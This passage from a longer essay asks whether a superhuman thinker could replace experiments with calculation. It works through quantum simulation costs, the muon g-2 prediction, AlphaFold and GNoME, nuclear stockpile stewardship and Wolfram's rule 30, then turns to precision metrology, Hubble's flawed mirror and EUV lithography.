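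Whoever was first, both groups found the system by reading sequences that other people had collected, and laboratory experiments are still needed to determine what the enzyme does. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli*, which again produced small RNA molecules, but they have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses that RNA. Amodei wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said that the preliminary results "don't demonstrate gene editing".

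## Calculation as a substitute for measurement

Biologists will need experiments to find out whether the ART enzyme edits genes, because nobody can calculate the answer from its sequence. But the enzyme consists of atoms, and physicists know the laws that govern atoms, so a good enough thinker might hope to compute the result instead of running the experiments.

Dario Amodei told an interviewer that "at some level, you just have to try things". In the discussion of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that the known physical laws are short enough to write on a postcard, and asked in what sense anyone who had them would still need an experiment. On this view, people need experiments to establish the laws, and after that experiments only save computation. The commenter conceded that experiments also teach us things the laws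 leave open, such as how living things work, and doubted that anyone could solve biology by simulating 50 to 100 kilograms of atoms. Another participant added that someone who knew every law would still have to learn what a dog is.

### The cost of an exact answer

For most of chemistry and biology, the main law is the equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. A student can solve it by hand for hydrogen, which has one electron, but the calculation grows rapidly with the number of particles. If each particle can be in one of two states, such as up or down, two particles have four possible combinations, and a full quantum description needs a separate number for each combination. Three hundred particles need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a computer that stored one number on every atom could hold only about one in twenty billion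 of the numbers needed.

Electrons in a crystal are even harder to describe, because each can be in many places. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even a crude grid with ten points in each direction gives each electron 1,000 possible positions, so the description needs 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers. The commenter is right that measuring a salt crystal saves computation, but no computer could do that computation.

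Most of these numbers hardly matter in ordinary materials. In the 1960s Walter Kohn and his colleagues showed that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how many there are on average at each point. On the same grid, describing the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. This approach, called density functional theory, would be exact if anyone knew the formula for how the electrons' interactions depend on their density. Nobody does, so physicists use approximations. The simplest treats the electrons near each point as if they were part of a uniform sea of electrons with the density found at that point.

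The band gap shows how well these approximations work. It is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. An LED with a gap of E electronvolts emits light with a wavelength in nanometres of about

λ = 1,240 / E

If the calculated band gap of an LED material is 2.3 electronvolts, the LED should emit green light at 540 nanometres. If the true gap is 10% smaller, the light will be orange, at 600 nanometres. The simple approximation for calculating band gaps is often wrong by a factor of two. For silicon, it gives about half the measured value of 1.1 electronvolts.

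A method called GW describes the interactions between electrons much better than the simple method but takes much longer. The time for the simple method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for GW grows as the fourth power. If a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the simple method and 100 minutes with GW, then 1,000 electrons would take about 17 hours with the simple method and nearly two years with GW. With 10,000 electrons, GW would take about 19,000 years. GW is also inexact. In calculations that Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published in 2006, the band gap was off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Later methods have reduced such errors but need even more computing.

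A superhuman thinker would probably find better approximations than these. How much better is an unsolved mathematical question. A fast and accurate method may not exist, however clever the thinker is. A large quantum computer could hold the state of 300 two-state particles in 300 quantum bits, which would help with some of these problems. But computer scientists have good reason to think that finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary quantum system is hard even for a quantum computer.

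Even a perfect method of calculation would need an accurate description of the material. Pure silicon conducts badly, but replacing one atom in a million with phosphorus increases the number of electrons free to carry a current by a factor of about five million. Calculating how a particular block of silicon behaves therefore requires measuring what is in it.

### The muon's magnetism

A first-principles calculation is a prediction computed from known physical laws, with few or no values fitted to measurements. One of the most precise such calculations concerns the muon, a short-lived particle that resembles an electron but is 207 times as heavy. A muon is a tiny magnet, and a number called g describes its strength. Dirac's equation, which led him to the positron, gives g as exactly 2. But in quantum physics, other particles constantly appear and vanish around the muon, which raises g by about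 a tenth of a percent. Physicists quote half the excess, a = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would also contribute to a, so a gap between the calculated and measured values could reveal them.

Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, give the final result of an experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago. The team stored muons in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. If g were exactly 2, a muon's magnetic axis would keep pace with its direction of travel. Because g is slightly larger, the axis gets ahead by

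f = a × eB / (2πm)

turns per second, where e is the muon's charge, m is its mass and B is the strength of the field. At 1.45 tesla this comes to about 229,000. When a muon decays, it emits a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly out along the muon's magnetic axis. The number of them hitting the detectors therefore rises and falls f times a second. To measure B, the team used nuclear magnetic resonance. Fermilab physicists outside the team had secretly shifted the experiment's clock, so the analysts could not steer towards an answer they expected. The result was a = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

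Physicists calculate the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, *a*, by adding up the contributions of the known forces. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that theorists agreed on in 2025, followed by the average of all the measurements.

| Contribution to a | Size (in units of 10⁻¹⁰) | Uncertainty |
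|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 11,658,471.88 | 0.02 |
| Weak force | 15.44 | 0.04 |
| Strong force, vacuum polarisation | 704.5 | 6.1 |
| Strong force, light-by-light scattering | 11.55 | 0.99 |
| Calculated total | 11,659,203.3 | 6.2 |
| Measured | 11,659,207.15 | 1.45 |

The strong force, which binds quarks together, contributes less than a hundredth of a percent of the total but nearly all the uncertainty. In the electromagnetic calculation, each correction is much smaller than the last, so theorists can stop after a few. At low energies the strong force is too strong for this to work. Most of the difficulty lies in vacuum polarisation, in which a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and back.

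For a long time physicists did not calculate this term from the laws at all. They worked it out from measurements of what happens when electrons and positrons collide, using

a(vacuum polarisation) = (αm / 3π)² ∫ K(s) R(s) / s² ds

Here s is the square of the collision energy, and R(s) is the measured rate at which collisions at that energy produce particles made of quarks, relative to a standard rate. α is the strength of electromagnetism, about 1/137, and K(s) is a slowly changing function that theorists can calculate. Dividing by s² gives most of the weight to low energies, where the collisions mainly produce pairs of particles called pions. The theoretical value therefore depended on measurements from colliders in Italy, Russia and California.

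In 2020, theorists used these data to calculate a total of 11,659,181.0, with an uncertainty of 4.3. When Fermilab announced its first result in 2021, the gap between the measured and predicted values was 4.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40,000 times, and many physicists hoped it came from undiscovered particles.

Meanwhile a group of physicists from Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal had calculated the vacuum polarisation directly from the theory of the strong force, using lattice QCD. They replaced a small box of space and time with a grid of points, generated thousands of random arrangements of the force's fields on it, each with the probability the theory assigns, and averaged over them. They needed measurements of only a few properties of known particles, to fix the quark masses and the scale of the grid. Their finest grid had about 400 million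 points, roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres apart. They repeated the calculation on seven grids and extrapolated to a spacing of zero. For their 2024 version they kept the data multiplied by secret random numbers until the analysis was finished, to guard against the same bias that Fermilab had guarded against by shifting its clock.

Their value was higher than the one from collider data and brought the prediction close to Fermilab's measurement. A group at Mainz and an American and British collaboration later obtained similar results. The latest version of the calculation takes less than 5% of the vacuum polarisation from collider data, at low energies where the experiments agree, and the prediction differs from the measured a by half a standard error.

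The older method had problems too, because the collider measurements it relied on disagreed. In 2023 a Russian experiment called CMD-3 measured a higher rate of pion production than earlier experiments had. Its result differs from that of KLOE, an Italian experiment, by more than five standard errors at some energies, according to *New precise measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026). Experts questioned the CMD-3 team at a series of seminars and found no mistake. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the collider results could not be combined in any meaningful way, and based the agreed prediction on lattice calculations alone.

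The conflict between prediction and measurement has thus become one between calculation and the older collider data. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) calculates a smaller term and finds a gap of 4.6 standard errors between its value and the one from collider data without CMD-3. Collider results may be moving towards the calculations. A pion measurement from BABAR, a detector in California that stopped taking data in 2008, was published in 2009. *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses BABAR's full archive with a different way of telling pions from muons. It finds a contribution of 525.9 between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV, in the units of the table, or 517.8 when the 2009 result is included. The new value is therefore higher than the old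 one and closer to the lattice calculations, but its uncertainty of about 5 is too large to settle the matter.

Calculation has done better here than many physicists expected, but it replaced only the colliders. The muon ring was still needed to check whether the known laws are complete, which no calculation from those laws can do. The prediction is about four times less certain than the measurement, so the check could still miss a small effect from new particles.

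### Protein structures

A learned predictor uses patterns in many measured cases to predict new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Trying every possible shape is hopeless because a chain of 100 amino acids, each with only three possible positions, would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. Kohli writes that finding one protein's structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

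AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that crystallographers and others have been filling since 1971. Even at $100,000 each, these structures would have cost $17 billion. AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge will often survive only if another mutation reverses the other. Amino acids that tend to change together are therefore probably neighbours in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

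Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error for a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Google DeepMind has since published predictions for over 200 million proteins, more than a thousand times the number of structures AlphaFold 2 was trained on.

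For many purposes, a prediction now replaces the first experiment. A biologist who wants to know roughly where a mutation lies in a protein can look it up in a minute. Crystallographers also use AlphaFold's predictions as starting guesses for the missing phases in their own data, which speeds up their work. But they still measure structures, and the archive gains more than 10,000 new ones a year.

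AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure are sometimes wrong. In 2023 the structural biologist Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared them with X-ray data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of even the parts predicted with the most confidence. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts only one shape for a protein, but many proteins need at least two to function. Haemoglobin, for instance, changes shape when it picks up oxygen.

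AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues at the University of Basel tested whether models of this kind had learned the underlying physics. On the computer, they replaced the amino acids that hold the molecule ATP in place in an enzyme. The models, including AlphaFold 3, still tended to put the ATP in the same pocket. Their training data probably included many similar enzymes with ATP there, and no pockets deliberately altered to stop it binding.

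More recent models address questions that AlphaFold leaves open, but each needed new kinds of data. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, predicts the range of shapes that a protein takes. Its training data included long simulations of moving proteins and hundreds of thousands of measurements of protein stability. Boltz-2, from a team at MIT and the company Recursion, predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. It learned from a large collection of laboratory binding measurements, and in some tests it was nearly as accurate as the best physical simulations while running about a thousand times faster. A superhuman thinker might learn more from the same data, but the proteins and conditions that nobody has measured would still be the hardest to predict.

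### Crystals and cells

Google DeepMind used a similar approach to look for new materials. Its system GNoME was trained on about 48,000 stable crystals found by experiment or calculation. It then proposed variations on known crystals and predicted their energies, because a crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials made from the same atoms has a lower energy. The search produced 2.2 million new crystals, of which GNoME predicted that 380,000 would be the most stable. Kohli calls this equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress, but adds that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising candidates.

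Materials chemists disputed how much of this was a discovery. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 380,000 crystals and found none that was strikingly new. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them useless for batteries or solar panels. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, which suggests that its predictions of stability are often right. Both the predictions and the criticism could be correct, because a stable crystal is not necessarily useful.

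A dispute about a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, exposed a physical problem with such predictions. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported that it had made dozens of new compounds in 17 days, from a list of computed candidates. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists went through its X-ray data and concluded that it had made no new materials. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones in which two elements are scattered at random over the same sites, whereas the computer had given every atom a fixed place. Heat favours the random arrangement. For two elements in equal amounts, mixing lowers the free energy of each site by

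kT × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 electronvolts, several times the typical error of GNoME's energies, which is 0.011 electronvolts per atom. A calculation that leaves out disorder can therefore be very precise and still pick the wrong crystal.

Biologists would like a learned predictor of what happens to a cell when they switch a gene on or off. Several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models on an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models had to predict how each pair would change the activity of the cell's other genes. The three researchers compared them with a rule that a child could apply:

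change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

None of the models beat the rule, although by definition it cannot predict any interaction between the two genes. The models also did no better than simple statistical methods for single genes that were not in their training data.

Researchers at Shift Bioscience, a biotechnology company, replied later in 2025 that the usual scores were at fault. Most genes barely change in such an experiment, so a method that always predicts the average change scores well without using any information about the gene in question. On scores the researchers had adjusted to allow for this, some deep-learning models did beat the simple methods. The result is encouraging but modest, and it depends on the choice of score.

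The gap between proteins and cells is probably due in large part to the data. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and the experiment covered 124 of those pairs in one kind of cancer cell. Protein shapes also stay much the same from one laboratory to another, while a cell's response depends on its type, its age and how it has been fed.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

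A third way to replace a measurement is to adjust a simulation until it reproduces past experiments and then use it in place of new ones. This method is best known from the upkeep of American nuclear weapons. The United States stopped nuclear testing in September 1992, after 1,054 tests, and its weapons laboratories have since had to judge without nuclear tests whether ageing weapons would still work.

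Designers of nuclear weapons had a good record of tests to start from. Their simulations contain numbers that they adjusted until the results matched the tests, sometimes without knowing why the adjustment was necessary. For decades, calculations of an exploding weapon appeared to violate the conservation of energy, and designers corrected for this by hand. Omar Hurricane and his colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California explained the anomaly in the 2000s. Until then, the correction was reliable only for weapons similar to those already tested.

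Scientists cannot tell from the old nuclear tests how ageing affects a weapon. Only about 0.14% of the plutonium decays in 50 years, but the decay leaves helium inside the metal and knocks atoms out of place. The laboratories made samples with some plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the usual kind, so that a few years in storage would do the damage of several decades. In 2006 an independent panel of scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least a century.

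The end of test explosions led the government to build more instruments. A machine at Los Alamos takes X-ray pictures of imploding mock-ups in which another heavy metal replaces the plutonium. In tunnels in Nevada, scientists compress small amounts of real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Livermore, 192 laser beams heat a target to temperatures and pressures like those in a weapon. Some of the fastest computers in the world simulate the weapons, and these experiments show where the simulations go wrong.

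A country with the same computers but no past nuclear tests would be in a weaker position, at least for complicated designs. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos were confident enough in their simple uranium bomb to use it without a full test, but they insisted on testing the plutonium bomb, which depended on squeezing a sphere evenly from all sides.

### When calculation is enough

Calculation can replace a measurement when the laws are known and there is a practical way to compute their consequences, as with vacuum polarisation, or when there are many measured examples similar to the new case, as with most proteins. Calculation is much more useful when the answers are easy to check. CASP can check a hundred predicted structures against measurements that laboratories have made anyway, but checking GNoME's 380,000 predicted crystals would require making them, and checking a simulated nuclear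 weapon would require exploding a real one. Errors such as the A-Lab's can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody can check the results.

Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that some systems resist prediction even when their laws are simple and completely known. Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, has studied rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the one he calls rule 30, a cell's new colour depends on itself and its two neighbours:

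new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Stephen Wolfram's Rule 30 generates rows of black and white cells, each from the row before. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram thinks nobody can find out what the millionth row looks like much faster than by working through the rows before it. He calls this computational irreducibility, and he expects AI to face the same limit as people because no shortcut exists.

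Wolfram also tried the prediction with a neural network. He trained it on 32 million examples of another such system, 64 cells wide, and tested whether it could continue new ones. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well and the complicated parts only roughly. This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because the network had about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that there is none. Wolfram hasn't proved that rule 30 lacks a shortcut either, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether one exists for its central column.

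He accepts that even irreducible systems have what he calls "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict with little effort. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a gas, but the gas's pressure follows a short formula. Science has done well partly because people chose to study such features. But doctors and engineers often cannot choose their questions and may need the details.

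Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a fast computer can still simulate a slow system in less time than the system itself takes. Astronomers can simulate a million years of planetary motion in far less than a million years. With atoms, the simulation usually takes longer than the real process. A simulation of a moving protein has to advance in steps of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds to capture the vibrations of the atoms, so a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second needs 500 billion steps. A computer that simulates a millionth of a second of folding per day would take almost three years, and the forces it used would still be approximate. The real protein folds in a thousandth of a second under the actual forces, so for many questions about molecules an experiment is more practical than a simulation.

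## Why new instruments need precision manufacturing and metrology first

A thinker who decides that an experiment is more practical than a simulation still needs an instrument with parts of the right shape. LIGO's mirrors and Bessel's telescope worked because people could shape glass and metal accurately and then check the result. Checking is part of metrology, the science of measurement, which also includes the standards and calibrations that make results comparable. A workshop can copy a good ruler, but somebody first had to make one without a better ruler to copy.

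### Accuracy without a reference

Suppose an engineer wants a flat metal plate but has nothing flat to compare it with. He can make two plates, coat one thinly with dye and rub the other over it. He then scrapes off the high spots marked by the dye and repeats this until the dye spreads evenly. The plates now match, but they may still be curved, because a slightly domed plate can fit a slightly hollow one.

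A third plate solves the problem. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above true flatness at corresponding points. Two plates match when the bumps on one fill the hollows in the other, so if all three pairs match,

a = −b, b = −c, a = −c

The first two equations give a = c. The third then gives a = −a, so a must be zero everywhere. But three plates with the same slight twist can match in every pair if the engineer always lines them up the same way, so he also has to rotate one plate by a quarter turn and check again.

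Joseph Whitworth, an English toolmaker, made the method famous in the 1830s and 1840s. In his own account, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he says he gave up grinding for scraping because ground surfaces "were never true". He was probably not the first to use three plates, since the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* says he was following Henry Maudslay, in whose London workshop he had worked. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay's surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, which would be about 250 nanometres, or half a wavelength of green light.

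The divisions around a circle must add up to 360 degrees, which gives a craftsman a built-in check. If he sets his compass to step off 5 degrees and the setting is one arcsecond too wide, the 72nd step overshoots the starting point by 72 arcseconds, which is much easier to see. Makers of navigating instruments used methods like this to divide their scales by hand, and a good scale took weeks.

In the 1770s Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, built a machine to mark the scales on instruments. His second dividing engine had a wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth, driven by a screw. One turn of the screw moved the wheel by a sixth of a degree, and a dial on the screw split each turn into 120 parts of 5 arcseconds. The operator fixed a blank scale to the wheel, turned the screw by the right amount and scratched a line. The Whipple Museum in Cambridge, which owns an early engine of this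 design, says the machine cut the work from weeks to hours. Jon Cooper, a historian at Stanford, says unskilled workers could do it in minutes.

Cheap and accurate sextants let sailors find their longitude from the Moon. The Moon moves against the stars by about 33 arcminutes an hour, so a sailor could work out the time in Greenwich from its angular distance to a given star. An error of one arcminute in that distance makes the time wrong by 1.8 minutes, during which the Earth turns through 27 arcminutes. In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a method that found longitude to within 30 arcminutes. Meeting that standard required a sextant accurate to about one arcminute, and Cooper notes that sextant scales were that accurate.

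Ramsden managed this before anyone had good surface plates. Grace's Guide suggests that he had to turn his large wheel with hand-held tools in a wooden lathe, and that the casting probably warped as he cut it. A sufficiently skilled and patient person could therefore sometimes build an accurate machine without first having the slightly less accurate one that would normally be needed to make it.

### Gauges and gratings

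Whitworth's standards let workshops that had never dealt with one another make parts that fitted together. In 1841 he proposed a single system of screw threads, when British railway companies all used different ones. During the Crimean War the Royal Navy needed engines for 90 gunboats in 90 days, and according to Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, different makers could share the job because they worked to his gauges.

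Whitworth also built a machine to compare metal bars. A wheel with 250 marks turned a 200-tooth wheel fixed to a screw with 20 threads to the inch. Turning the first wheel by one mark moved the screw 1/(20 × 200 × 250) of an inch, or a millionth of an inch. Whitworth claimed to detect differences that small. Science Museum Group's *Micrometer type mechanical comparator* calls the claim exaggerated and records that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later showed it to be untrue. Temperature changes alone would have made such measurements difficult, because an inch of steel grows by a millionth of an inch when it warms by about 0.08 °C. A machine with a very fine scale can therefore be much less accurate than the scale implies.

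The American physicist Henry Rowland needed real accuracy at nearly that level. From 1882 he used an engine at Johns Hopkins University to rule diffraction gratings, mirrors covered in thousands of fine parallel grooves that spread light into its colours. The smallest difference in wavelength a grating can separate is

Δλ = λ / (mN)

where N is the number of grooves and m is a whole number, 1 for the brightest spectrum. A grating six inches wide with 14,438 grooves to the inch has about 87,000 grooves.

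The grooves also have to be evenly spaced. If the screw that advances the engine pushes a little too far and then not far enough on every turn, the grating produces false lines, called ghosts, beside each real one. A ghost's brightness relative to the real line is roughly (πe/d)², where d is the distance between grooves and e is the size of the error. Rowland's grooves were 1,760 nanometres apart, so an error of only 10 nanometres gave ghosts about 1/3,000 as bright as the true lines. Rowland improved his screw by applying the principle of the three plates. He turned it in a long nut with abrasive for days, repeatedly reversing the nut so that the screw and nut wore down each other's errors.

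In 1862 Michael Faraday looked for an effect of magnetism on the yellow light of a sodium flame and found none. Pieter Zeeman, in Leiden, read about the attempt and repeated it in 1896 with one of Rowland's gratings. The lines widened. A field of one tesla shifts them by about 0.016 nanometres, and resolving that shift takes a grating with some 36,000 grooves. Faraday's prism could not resolve nearly so small a shift, so the experiment had to wait 34 years for more precisely made gratings. Hendrik Lorentz inferred from the size of the effect that the light came from charged particles with a charge-to-mass ratio about a thousand times that of a hydrogen ion. Physicists soon identified these particles as electrons.

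Machine shops supplied other instruments too. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, noted that the accuracy of Michelson's interferometer, a forerunner of LIGO, depended directly on how flat its sliding tracks were.

### An error budget for a telescope mirror

An error budget is a list of everything that can make an instrument inaccurate, with a limit for each item, chosen so that the total stays acceptable. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is

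E = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

For a telescope mirror, E is the wavefront error, the typical difference in the distance that light travels by way of different parts of the mirror. A bump 10 nanometres high shortens the path by 20, since the light goes there and back. The share of light that ends up in the sharp centre of a star's image, compared to a perfect mirror, is about

S = e^(−(2πE/λ)²)

NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) implies a tolerance of 0.04 wavelengths of red laser light, or 25 nanometres, for a mirror 2.4 metres wide. A mirror that just meets this tolerance gives a star's image 94% of the peak brightness a perfect mirror would give in that red light, but only 67% in ultraviolet light of 250 nanometres. Because reflection doubles any error in the surface, the surface can depart from its ideal shape by only 12 or 13 nanometres, equivalent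 to a ripple half a millimetre high on a lake 100 kilometres wide.

The table divides the 25 nanometres. The first two entries come from figures in NASA's report, and the other four are invented but plausible. "Template" means the optical device that shows the polishers what shape to aim for.

| Source of error | Budget (nm) | With Hubble's actual template (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between mirror and template | 9 | 9 |
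| Error in the template | 6 | 253 |
| Release from gravity in orbit | 15 | 15 |
| Mounting | 12 | 12 |
| Temperature | 10 | 10 |
| Reflective coating | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 254 |

The squares of the errors add up, so the largest error affects the total most. Perfect polishing would have lowered the planned total only from about 25 nanometres to 23, and would have made no visible difference to the telescope NASA launched.

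### How Hubble's mirror came out wrong

Perkin-Elmer polished the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror between 1978 and 1981. The mirror had to be slightly flatter towards the edge than a sphere, which made it hard to test. The company used a null corrector, which consists of two small mirrors and a lens. It reshapes a beam of light so that the light meets a correctly shaped mirror at right angles everywhere and returns along the same path. The returning light then forms straight stripes, and any error in the mirror's shape bends them.

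Technicians had to place the lens to within 10 micrometres. They set the distance with a metal rod, by bouncing a focused beam off its polished end through a small hole in a cap. The cap had a dull coating so that only the rod would reflect, but some of the coating had chipped off around the hole. NASA's investigators concluded that the beam had most likely reflected from the bare metal of the cap, which left the lens 1.3 millimetres too far away. The adjusting screws could not move the lens as far as the measurement required, so the technicians added spacers. Nobody measured the distance again, and the rod was too long to fit into the assembled device.

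If the error grows in proportion to the distance, a lens 10 micrometres out of place would have added about 2 nanometres, well within the error budget. The actual misplacement was 130 times larger and produced an error ten times the tolerance for the whole mirror. The polishers matched the mirror to the faulty template to within 9 nanometres. After its launch in April 1990, the Hubble Space Telescope spread 70% of a star's light over a circle 0.7 arcseconds in radius instead of 0.1. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the flaw threatened as many as half of the planned observations.

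Two other devices had shown the fault. One mimicked a perfect mirror, so the main null corrector should have produced straight stripes with it but didn't. The other, a simpler null corrector made only of lenses, showed the same kind of error in the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed both devices because they considered them less accurate than the main corrector. The main corrector had been designed to be more accurate, but the lens device was accurate to better than 0.02 wavelengths, and the error was 0.4 wavelengths. Two devices of different design were also unlikely to have matching faults by chance. Eastman Kodak, which made a spare mirror, had tested it with two different null correctors, and the investigators believed that the spare was correct.

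Fully testing the assembled Hubble telescope would have required a flat mirror and a spherical mirror at least as large as Hubble's own, and would have cost about as much as the whole optical assembly. A cruder test could have caught an error this large. NASA blamed reliance on one test method, a shortage of outside optical experts, and managers distracted by rising costs and a threat to cancel the project. Perkin-Elmer had kept the null corrector, the device used to test the mirror, exactly as it was, so engineers could work out the mirror's true shape. In December 1993, astronauts installed optics with the opposite error.

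### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The most demanding factories today print computer chips. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and the narrowest line it can print is about

w = k × λ / NA

This is Abbe's limit with one half replaced by k, a factor that depends on the process. With ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 1.35 (reached by putting water under the lens) and k = 0.28, w is 40 nanometres. Manufacturers went below that by printing a layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k = 0.32, w is 13 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33 and about 8 nanometres at the newer aperture of 0.55.

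Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum. Ordinary mirrors hardly reflect the light, so the German company Zeiss coats its mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, so that the faint reflections from all the layers reinforce one another, as they do in Bragg's crystals. The best of these mirrors reflect about 70% of the light. Less than 3% is left after ten mirrors, so the source has to be very bright.

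The source fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. One pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits light at the right wavelength. The laser comes from Trumpf, another German company, and engineers in San Diego developed the source. ASML, in the Netherlands, assembles the machines and is the only company that sells them.

The error budget shows why Zeiss has so few competitors. For a sharp image the total wavefront error should be under about a fourteenth of a wavelength, or 0.96 nanometres. Six mirrors project the pattern, and each doubles its own surface error. If they share the budget equally, each surface can be off by only

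0.96 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres

This is about the width of an atom, and some sixty times stricter than the limit for Hubble's mirror.

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and colleagues were sceptical. Samsung and TSMC began making chips in large numbers with EUV machines in 2018 and 2019, more than thirty years later, though the principle had been clear for most of that time. Around 2012 the light sources still produced only about 10 watts, and they took about five more years to reach the roughly 250 watts that chipmakers wanted. Engineers had to test and rebuild the source repeatedly, and also had to keep the exploding tin that produces the light from coating the nearest mirror.

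### Mokyr's feedback between science and technology

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has an explanation for why such chains speed up over time. He distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. Before about 1800, he argues, inventors often improved a technique without knowing why it worked, so progress soon stalled. After that, the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other, as better techniques gave scientists instruments and puzzles, and their explanations let engineers improve the techniques further.

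The steam engine shows the process. When the ironmaster John Wilkinson ordered one of James Watt's engines in 1775, gaps of up to half an inch between piston and cylinder let out so much steam that the engine could barely run. Wilkinson bored the cylinder with a method he had developed for cannon, which cut the gaps to a twentieth of an inch, according to Works in Progress' *Digression 1*. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, asked how much work an ideal engine could get from heat, and his answer became part of thermodynamics. Physicists used thermodynamics to design machines that liquefied gases, and Kamerlingh Onnes's liquid helium led to the discovery of superconductivity. Magnets wound from superconducting wire now steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider.

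The argument is convincing as history but gives little indication of how fast the loop could turn. It took 136 years to get from Wilkinson's cylinder to superconductivity. A better thinker could have shortened some of that delay, since hardly anyone read Carnot for a decade after he published. A better thinker could also have shortened the path to EUV's layered mirrors, which came out of X-ray research in the 1970s and which astronomers also use to photograph the Sun. But in each turn of the loop, somebody also has to build something. Mokyr himself credits much of Britain's early lead to its many skilled mechanics, who could make other people's designs work.

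### Which links a superhuman thinker could shorten

Hubble's mirror is good evidence that thought could speed up metrology. NASA's investigators judged that skilled scientists had designed the telescope well. The failure came later, when people explained away data that showed the fault. A thinker who read every test record would probably have found the error in 1981 with no new equipment. But it would have needed access to the records, and Perkin-Elmer kept even its own quality inspectors out of the room where technicians assembled the device used to test the mirror.

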